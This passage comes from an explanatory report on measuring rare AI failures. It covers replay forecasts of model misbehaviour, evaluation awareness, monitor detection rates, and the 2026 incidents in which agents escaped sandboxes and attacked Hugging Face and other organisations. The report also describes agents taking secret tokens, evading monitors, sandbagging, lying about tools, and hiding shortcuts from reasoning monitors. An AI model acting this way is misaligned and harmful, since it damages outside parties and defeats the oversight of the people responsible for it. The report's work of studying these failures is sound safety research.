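| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | A score and cut-off that define failure | About a million stories; 10,000 answers per harmful request | About 1 in 100,000 |

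### Defining the failure

None of these methods needs a physical threshold, because the researchers define the failure. This avoids having to extrapolate to an unknown point of failure, but makes the estimate depend on the definition. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) treats defining the event as the first stage of any such study. Its examples are stories that are unusually hard to read and stories that the model was very unlikely to write. A computer can measure both properties exactly, but whether an answer is dangerous is much harder to define.

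The definition of failure can change the result as much as the choice of method. In another of the toxic-story tests, Liu and colleagues lowered the classifier score that counted as toxic from 5 to 3, and the measured probability rose nearly sevenfold, from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. The weighted ensemble could reuse its old samples, and its estimates stayed within 15% of the new value. Two methods that had concentrated on stories scoring above 5 gave estimates about 60% too low. A developer that discovers a new kind of harm after testing has the same problem, because samples targeted at the old failures may contain almost none of the new ones.

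Harm also requires more than a bad output. An answer with the right keyword may repeat common knowledge, and anyone trying to misuse it would still need materials and skill. Insecure code does damage only if a programmer uses it and an attacker finds the weakness. The estimated probability is therefore a near-miss rate, and it is an upper bound on the rate of harm only if the definition of a bad output covers every harmful one.

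Suppose a developer estimates that in one session per million, its coding agent tries to delete a live database without being asked. Over 10 million sessions, the developer should expect about ten attempts. Each attempt is an initiating event in an event tree, and without the estimate, the developer could learn the rate of these events only by waiting for them to happen. How many of the ten attempts destroy any data depends on the barriers, which the developer has to test separately.

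## Replaying past conversations: forecast failure rates checked after release

Jones and colleagues suggested building test sets from past usage, and OpenAI now does something similar. Before it releases a model, it replays old conversations with the new model in place of the old one and counts how often the new model misbehaves. After the release, it counts again in real conversations to check how accurate the forecast was.

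Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
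4. For each kind of misbehaviour, a grader (another language model with fixed instructions) counts the replies that show it. The share of replies is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader counts the same misbehaviour in real replies.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026, and produced forecasts for the last three models. The researchers tracked 20 categories, including hate speech, false claims to have finished a task, and "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

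### Why it helps to know the exposure

OpenAI chooses how many replies to grade before and after the release, so it knows the exposure and can compare the two failure rates even if many more people use the new model. Hospitals usually cannot make this comparison, because they rarely know how many chances for error there were for the incidents reported.

The detection probability is still unknown, but it matters less here. If the grader misses half the false claims about finished work, the forecast and the observed rate will both be half the true rate and still match. A good match therefore shows that OpenAI can predict what its grader will flag, which is not quite the same as predicting misbehaviour. False alarms are a bigger worry for rare categories. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would add 10 per 100,000 to both figures, which is more than the observed rate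 for GPT-5.4 in five of the 20 categories.

The known exposure also covers only part of OpenAI's business. The sample left out corporate accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, software that other companies build on the models, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Across all three releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would have been about 7 or 15. The worst errors were much larger. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4.

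| Category (rates per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished a task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
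| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted that almost exactly. But it forecast only 1,700 cases of calculator hacking per 100 million replies, and the actual rate was 35,200, about 21 times as high. Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

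### Two simpler forecasts

A forecast is worth the effort only if it beats simpler methods. The simplest is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. Williams and colleagues used this as one baseline and took the other from "Challenging Prompts", a set of real queries that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already reports results on these prompts when it releases a model. The researchers converted those results into predicted rates by fitting a line between the results and the actual rates for the three earlier models. They could do this only for the nine categories of disallowed content that the prompts cover.

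They also registered their forecasts publicly, so that nobody could adjust them to fit the results. The first set dates from March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. GPT-5.4 was in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. After looking, they found and corrected two errors in the baselines.

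| Forecasts | Categories won against the previous model's rate | Categories won against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April 20, before anyone saw the outcomes | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| With errors corrected afterwards | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

(The p-value is the probability of an overall score at least this favourable if the simulation were no better than the baseline. The score gives more weight to some categories than others, so it can disagree with the number of wins.)

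The simulation probably predicts failure rates better than Challenging Prompts, although the only forecasts that OpenAI finished before the release did not show this convincingly. It did not predict them better than assuming no change from the previous model's rate. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, both methods had a median error of a factor of about 1.5, but the simulation's largest error was a factor of 21, compared with about five for assuming no change.

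Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better when rates changed substantially. It was closer than the previous model's rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Part of this advantage comes from selecting the categories that changed most, where assuming no change is bound to do badly. Still, a developer most needs a warning about large changes, and the previous model's rate can never provide one.

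### Predicting the direction of change

A developer may only need to know whether a problem will get better or worse. To predict this, the researchers compared the simulated rates for the new and old models, so any constant bias in the simulation cancels out. Across the three releases, the rate for a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

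Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance.

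The 92% also applies to cases that OpenAI could identify only after release, because beforehand it knows the size of the predicted change but not the size of the actual one. Six of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 implied that a rate would change by a factor of roughly two or more from GPT-5.2's observed rate. Four were right about the direction. The other two, for fabricated facts and calculator hacking, predicted falls, but both rates rose.

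### Where the errors came from

The forecasts could have failed because people used GPT-5.4 differently from GPT-5.2, or because the simulation did not reproduce the conditions in which ChatGPT runs. To separate these two causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any difference between the replayed and observed failure rates had to come from the simulation.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a mismatch, since fixed, between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves ChatGPT. This is encouraging, because OpenAI can improve its software more easily than it can predict its users. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products released a few months apart, and a model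 that can do new kinds of work may change what people ask for.

In a typical category, rates also varied more from week to week under one model than between models, perhaps partly because OpenAI kept adjusting its instructions to the models. This helps explain why the previous rate was hard to beat as a forecast. It also suggests sampling the most recent conversations, whereas the study sampled from a longer period.

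### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's private conversations, so the team also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time.

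Replaying old conversations can reveal faults in a newer model. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on replayed WildChat conversations as in real use, although the conversations were at least a year older than the model. But the method's prediction errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, such as lying about tools, as for the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so the sample contained little of the long, tool-heavy work in which such problems arise.

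Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. An outsider could make the same comparison, but could check the results only if the companies published their own failure rates.

### When the model notices the test

If a model notices that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave differently. This can severely bias the measured failure rate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000 real conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate will be 1 per 100,000. Evaluation awareness can also raise the measured rate, since a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may be more careless than it would be in a real company.

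Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in several ways. In one, a separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it was a test. In another, a monitor searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was being tested for alignment.

| | Judged to be a test | Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test |
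|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% |

Replay nearly removes the difference because the conversations are real up to the last reply. The coding test also shows why monitoring the model's reasoning is not enough. The model never mentioned an alignment test while solving the examples, although the separate copy recognised every one as a test.

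### Replaying the work of coding agents

Replay is harder for agents, because an agent's next step depends on what its tools return. If an agent deletes a file in a replay, the real file must remain, but the agent still needs a believable response. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools. This simulator can look up what happened in the original session, run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, consult past tool responses and read some live services without changing them.

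Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra resources and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had them. Guessing would give 50%. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, misaligned behaviour occurred at rates close to those in the original sessions. This supports the simulator, but it does not forecast how a new model will behave.

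OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It replayed 54,218 internal tasks with Astra and with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a monitor rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

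| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.5% | 13.6% |
| Tasks in which the model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Both models received the same tasks, so a difference in exposure cannot explain the 53% fall in serious flags. The counts are small, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives only simulated rates, so readers cannot compare the forecast with what Astra did after release.

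Evaluation awareness makes the result harder to interpret. Its rate was 0.76% in the original sessions and about 13 times as high for Astra in the replay, although the original sessions came from a mixture of models. The judge also had an easier task than in the earlier study, since the simulator fooled it 42.6% of the time. When OpenAI looked only at tasks in which neither model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags.

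That check misses any suspicions a model doesn't write down. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its reasoning, so its true rate of evaluation awareness may be higher than the measured rate, as the AI news site Transformer notes. Even a modest rate could matter if Astra's suspicions were concentrated in the riskiest tasks. If it noticed the test in 10% of tasks, but these included half of the tasks in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, the forecast would be half the true rate of misbehavior.

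### Rare failures and actual harm

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Extrapolating from near misses could forecast the rate of a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. But OpenAI would have to grade about 100 million real conversations to check that forecast against ten cases.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a higher detection threshold. The researchers assumed that their audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, the 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 would reliably reveal only problems that occur more than about three times in 100,000. The only evidence for the assumption is one case, calculator hacking, which the audit would have found before the release of GPT-5.1.

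Old conversations may also contain few of the tasks that only a new model can attempt. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks, which showed new kinds of failure during limited internal use. OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures, and the company paused access to the model.

Even an accurate forecast covers only misbehaviour, because the grader counts replies and not their consequences. The average harm per instance of misbehaviour surely differs between categories, so OpenAI cannot add up the 20 rates to measure harm. The Codex replays use a simulator so that nothing real is damaged, but this means they cannot show how much damage the same actions would cause in real use.

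## AI agents inside the companies that build them: monitor alerts and the 2026 break-ins

OpenAI's employees also use coding agents to do work on real files and servers. In March 2026 the company reported on several months of monitoring this work. Across tens of millions of runs, the monitor raised no alerts at its highest severity level. It raised about 1,000 at a moderate level, many of them because employees were deliberately testing it.

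The monitor, a language model called GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything an agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning. It covered about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic and sent the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes. Among other things, it caught agents disguising commands to get them past monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had found no sabotage and no scheming, which means a model secretly pursuing its own goals.

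### What a zero at the highest level supports

If there were 20 million runs, then by the rule of three the most severe behaviour occurred in fewer than one run in 6.7 million, provided the monitor recognised every case. If it recognised only half of them, for example, the limit would double.

| Share of severe runs that the monitor catches | Upper limit on severe runs among 20 million | Upper limit on the rate |
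|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 1 in 6.7 million |
| 80% | 4 | 1 in 5.3 million |
| 50% | 6 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 10% | 30 | 1 in 670,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 1 in 67,000 |

The middle column would be the same for 2 million runs or 200 million. More runs without an alert lower the limit on the rate, but not on the number of severe cases that went unnoticed.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how much misbehaviour such monitors catch by giving several AI models transcripts that people had already labelled. With the false-alarm rate set at 5% of the harmless transcripts, the best model caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating to get a better score) and about 80% of the sandbagging (an agent hiding what it can do).

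OpenAI's monitor must have used a much stricter threshold for moderate severity. False alarms on 5% of 20 million runs would have produced a million alerts, but the monitor raised about 1,000, or one per 20,000 runs. A stricter monitor usually misses more, so a catch rate of 80% may be too optimistic for behaviour that is hard to recognise. OpenAI found that the monitor had flagged every case employees had reported on their own, but cases that people notice are probably easier to catch than the rest.

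The deliberate tests could provide a better estimate, as planted errors would in a hospital pharmacy, but only for attacks that employees could think of. OpenAI would need to record every test, including those the monitor missed. Without that record, the tests only inflate the count of moderate alerts.

An alert can also be a false alarm, a near miss or a failure, so a count of alerts is not a count of near misses. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build software on its models, explains that an alert means only that someone should review what the agent did. The monitor works in the background, so the agent may finish an action before the monitor flags it, and stopping the agent does not undo the action. The system does not cover requests sent through Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's interfaces for developers, so a developer calculating an alert rate should leave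 those requests out of the exposure.

Rates also vary greatly between groups of users. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a single AI judge to look for "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens a check or review without permission. The judge found severe cases in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection. In 3,671 sessions from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study, it found them in 0.0%, which after rounding could mean one case or none. The rates differed by a factor of more than 30 with the same judge and definition, so a low rate in one company's coding work is weak evidence about any other use of the same agents.

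### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a test called ExploitGym rather than doing an employee's coding work, and the monitoring behind the March figures did not cover the test. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes the test's 898 tasks, in which a model has to turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack.

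OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test the models' full capabilities. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agents could reach the outside world only to install software packages, through an internal server running a program called Artifactory. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, used it to reach the internet, and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

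Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the intrusion the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models.

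| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents start leaving each other messages in Artifactory. An internal team sees an agent doing this, and also sees agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to agents using the message board to move through the network, and let the evaluation continue. |
| Early July | Agents compromise Artifactory and cause an outage. |
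| July | Agents reach the internet through the unknown flaw and break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose model was responsible. |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

The break-in is consistent with the March figures, because those figures covered employees' coding tasks and left out evaluations, including the runs in which OpenAI asked its most capable models to attack software with some safeguards off. Suppose there were 100,000 such runs alongside 20 million ordinary ones, and one of them led to a break-in. The rate would be one in 100,000 for the evaluations but about one in 20 million for all runs together. Including the evaluations would barely increase the total number of runs, although they carried most of the risk.

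OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the same behaviour would have been much less dangerous in ordinary use. But those guardrails were not running in OpenAI's evaluations, so it cannot use the detection probability from its products to interpret an absence of alerts there.

OpenAI needed an action level, rather than a probability, to act on the warnings in May and June. A rule to stop any evaluation in which an agent reaches the internet without permission, for example, would have applied about a month before the June alert. The company acknowledges that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. As with the close passes near Washington's airport, it is easy to choose the right rule after the accident. But even one instance of unauthorized internet access would have justified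 a pause, because the agents were taking a hacking test and the sandbox was the main barrier between them and other people's computers.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every evaluation and every reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The training runs matter because OpenAI found that agents in one of them had increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their tools were missing or broken, and had sometimes earned rewards for it. A rate measured early in such a run would be too low by the end.

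### What Anthropic found when it looked back

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three incidents. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations and found that in six of them Claude models had reached the open internet and attacked real organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reports that in one incident Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software.

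The review had missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's search had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. As at OpenAI, the incident was missed because the review's coverage was incomplete, not because someone had examined the run and wrongly judged it harmless.

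Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed the search also knew about these four beforehand. The result doesn't show how many milder cases there were, and a near-miss rate would need that count.

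In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a challenge in a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

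These investigations give very different rates, depending on the exposure.

| What happened | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four incidents at Anthropic | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |
| Six runs at Anthropic, in the three incidents found first | 141,006 evaluation runs that might have had internet access | 1 in 23,500 |
| Nine runs at the UK AI Security Institute | 43 runs with internet access | 1 in 5 |

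The first rate is almost meaningless, because most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. The second still includes runs in which the network was properly sealed. If only 500 of the 141,006 runs had been connected, the rate among those would have been 1.2%. The third comes closest to a conversion factor, since it estimates how often this model does something unsanctioned to outsiders when the network no longer stops it. It rests on only 43 runs of one challenge, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 36%, and other tasks may give quite different results.

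The four incidents at Anthropic are also not independent evidence, because they all happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. If that partner had configured its network correctly, Anthropic might have found no incidents, although its models would have been just as prone to attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both a failure of operational security and models that reasoned their way into harmful actions to finish a narrow task.

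### Which of these were near misses?

The January incident was a failure. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its intended target unreachable and then looked for other machines. It found one belonging to someone else and used a password stored there to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed the settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information.

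The incident was also a near miss for something worse. The session ended only because the model had used up its token budget, and no safeguard or person had stepped in. Similarly, the explosion at the Torrance refinery wrecked part of the plant but narrowly missed the acid.

Whether the other cases were near misses depends on what counts as harm. If harm includes any unauthorised access to someone else's computer, all four of Anthropic's incidents and the break-in at Hugging Face were failures. If it means only lasting damage, some of them might be near misses. In the UK institute's test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted, but the maintainer might disagree. A company should settle its definition before it starts counting, or it will be tempted to call every embarrassing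 failure a near miss.

The events at OpenAI in May are better described as precursors. Agents had reached the internet without permission, which is a step toward a break-in, but nobody has reported that they harmed anyone at that stage.

Sealed evaluations may contain many more near misses that nobody has counted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the UK institute replayed its scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. If other models behave the same way, believing they are in a simulation is not what makes them attack, and only the seal on the network keeps an out-of-scope attack from harming a real target.

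Suppose a model attacks something out of scope in one evaluation run in 1,000, and one run in 10,000 is not properly isolated from real networks. If the two are unrelated, one run in 10 million will lead to an attack on a real target. A company can measure the first rate from its transcripts and the second by testing its networks, without waiting for a break-in. But the two may well be related, since a model may start to explore because a faulty set-up has made its task impossible.

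This happened in January. When the model could no longer reach its target, it used a command to abandon the task, but the command failed because of another mistake in the set-up. Unable to quit or reach its target, it looked for other machines. It tried to give up seven more times over the whole run. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses difficult tasks that gave agents no safe way out. Failed attempts to quit would therefore be a useful precursor to count, and they are easy to find in a log. The share of evaluations in which the quit command works could serve as a leading indicator, much like the share of safety valves that pass inspection.

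### Checking what the monitor did not flag

A developer can estimate how much its monitor misses by taking a closer look at a random sample of unflagged runs. OpenAI's October 2026 system does this with a 5% sample. The rest of the system has several layers, starting with probes that read a model's internal calculations and ending with a human response.

Suppose that agents complete a million runs in a month. The monitor flags 2,000 of them, and reviewers confirm that the agent misbehaved in 400. The reviewers then examine a random 5% of the other 998,000 runs, which is 49,900, and find ten more cases. Each of these stands for about 20 cases among all the unflagged runs, so the monitor missed about 200:

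**detection probability = 400 ÷ (400 + 200) = 67%**

Because the reviewers found only ten cases, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 370. The detection probability is therefore between 52% and 81%. This range is still far more informative than the 400 confirmed cases alone, which would be compatible with any detection probability above zero.

If the reviewers had found nothing in the sample, the monitor could still have missed up to 60 cases. That would be a good result for minor misbehaviour, since the monitor would have caught at least 87% of it, but it would offer little reassurance about break-ins at other companies. If five break-in runs had escaped the monitor, a 5% sample would have had a 77% chance of containing none of them.

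The developer can improve those odds by sampling unevenly. If 10,000 of the unflagged runs involved passwords or other credentials, reviewers could examine all of those and about 4% of the rest for the same total effort. Each case found among the rest would then represent about 25 such cases. This works only if the developer can guess where the severe cases are likely to be, and it cannot cover runs that never entered the system. For example, a 5% sample of employees' coding tasks would not have included any runs of ExploitGym.

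### Who checks the sample?

People cannot read 50,000 long transcripts a month, so AI does most of the checking. METR faced this problem when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. As Hall and Thompson recount, the agents involved left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million fragments of files on their message board. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse them, but warned that the models were often unreliable and might have made mistakes nobody caught.

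False alarms are one difficulty. An auditor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs would raise about 2,500 false alarms in the sample of 49,900, which had only ten real cases, and people would have to review every alarm. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but not for work that requires catching nearly every case.

Even an estimate of how common a behaviour is becomes unreliable when the behaviour is rare. A developer can subtract the expected number of false alarms from total alerts, but it has to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in that rate would change the expected number by 50, five times the number of real cases. The method works much better for more common behaviour, such as the monitor evasion in SWE-chat, which occurred in about one session in 50.

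Blind spots that the auditor shares with the monitor are harder to correct for. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it used as an auditor, often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the break-in. In the example above, if the auditor recognised only half of the cases the monitor had missed, the ten cases found would represent 400 misses instead of 200, and the detection probability would be 50%. If the auditor had exactly the same blind spots as the monitor, it would find nothing and the monitor would appear perfect. OpenAI checks each run several times with different monitors, including older models, which should help as long as their blind spots differ.

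Some misbehaviour may leave nothing obvious to flag. OpenAI's staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was underperforming when the company's monitors had not. An agent that deletes a database leaves a command in the log, but poor work could equally be an honest failure. Someone who knows how well the model usually does can notice the difference, while an auditor reading one transcript at a time may have nothing to compare it with. Sampling more transcripts would not solve this problem, so it would be more useful to compare the model's results across similar tasks.

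In OpenAI's own tests, Astra could also underperform undetected when researchers told it to. Because the tests were adversarial, they show that the model can do this but don't measure how often it does so unprompted. After publishing the model's system card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in the monitoring OpenAI had in place in July.

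### Why the conversion factor moves

Even if a developer knew its detection probability exactly, it would still need the conversion factor, which changes as models become more capable. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

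If harm is rare because models have limited capability, a long record of harmless misbehaviour provides little reassurance about the next model. Suppose agents try to leave their sandbox 100 times a month and succeed once in 10,000 attempts. The developer would expect one escape about every eight years. If a new model tries just as often but succeeds once in 100 attempts, the developer should expect one escape a month, and could not have predicted the increase from the number of attempts.

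Changes of this kind can happen quickly. In the ExploitGym results that Willison quotes, the success rate more than doubled between one model and the next, from 54 of 898 tasks (6%) for GPT-5.4 to 120 (13%) for GPT-5.5. The models that broke into Hugging Face were newer than both.

In the replay of OpenAI's internal tasks, Astra received serious flags about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That improvement would disappear if each of Astra's serious missteps were a little more than twice as likely to cause harm. Nobody has published that likelihood for either model, and many of the flagged actions would have needed no special skill to do damage. But Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates as reaching its "Critical" level of ability in cybersecurity, so it would be unsafe to assume that the two models' missteps are equally likely to cause harm. A developer can check by staging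 the same dangerous situations with each new model and counting how many get past the barriers.

The conversion factor can also rise because a model becomes better at hiding what it does, or stops mentioning it. Google described an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

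Suppose a monitor that reads the model's reasoning stops 90% of the shortcuts the model mentions and 20% of those it does not. If Google's percentages are shares of all the shortcuts taken, 18% would have got past this monitor before the penalty and 35% afterwards. Each shortcut would be about twice as likely to go through, yet the developer would see far fewer alerts and might take the drop as proof that the training had worked. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

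## Public AI incident databases and reporting laws: counts without exposure

Most people cannot search AI companies' transcripts to find out how often AI systems cause harm. They can use public databases, which mostly collect news reports of AI incidents, and whatever becomes public from the reports that some governments now require companies to file. Both sources give counts of incidents but rarely the exposure, meaning how much the systems were used, so a rising count can reflect more danger, more use or more attention from journalists.

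### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and filters them. It covers "harms or near harms", so a near miss can qualify. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses software to search the news. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, such as an injury, damage to property or a violation of rights, and the monitor labels potential dangers as hazards. "Hazard" is broader than "near miss", because a danger can exist without any event that came close to causing harm.

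The harm framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research group, distinguishes harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur, and includes a category for near misses. It is one of several schemes the AI Incident Database uses to classify its entries. But Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, report that nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database, so nobody can look up what share of its incidents were near misses.

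In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents, based on 5,300 reports. By late September 2026 its numbering had reached incident 1,697 and report 7,977. If nearly all the numbers are in use, the number of recorded incidents grew by about 40% in 11 months, but some of the new entries describe older events. One of the latest describes a Kansas police lieutenant arrested in 2022 for using a licence-plate reader to track his wife. This was deliberate misuse of a system that worked as intended, which is a different kind of event from an AI agent deleting a database.

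The OECD monitor lets users download only 100 results at a time, and a total would mean little anyway, because the monitor often counts an event more than once. The break-in at Hugging Face has at least four entries. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) dates from July 20, the day before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Two more followed on July 21 and July 28. In August, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combined the break-in with incidents at Meta and Anthropic in a single entry.

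Duplicates can also distort trends. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

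### Borrowing from public health

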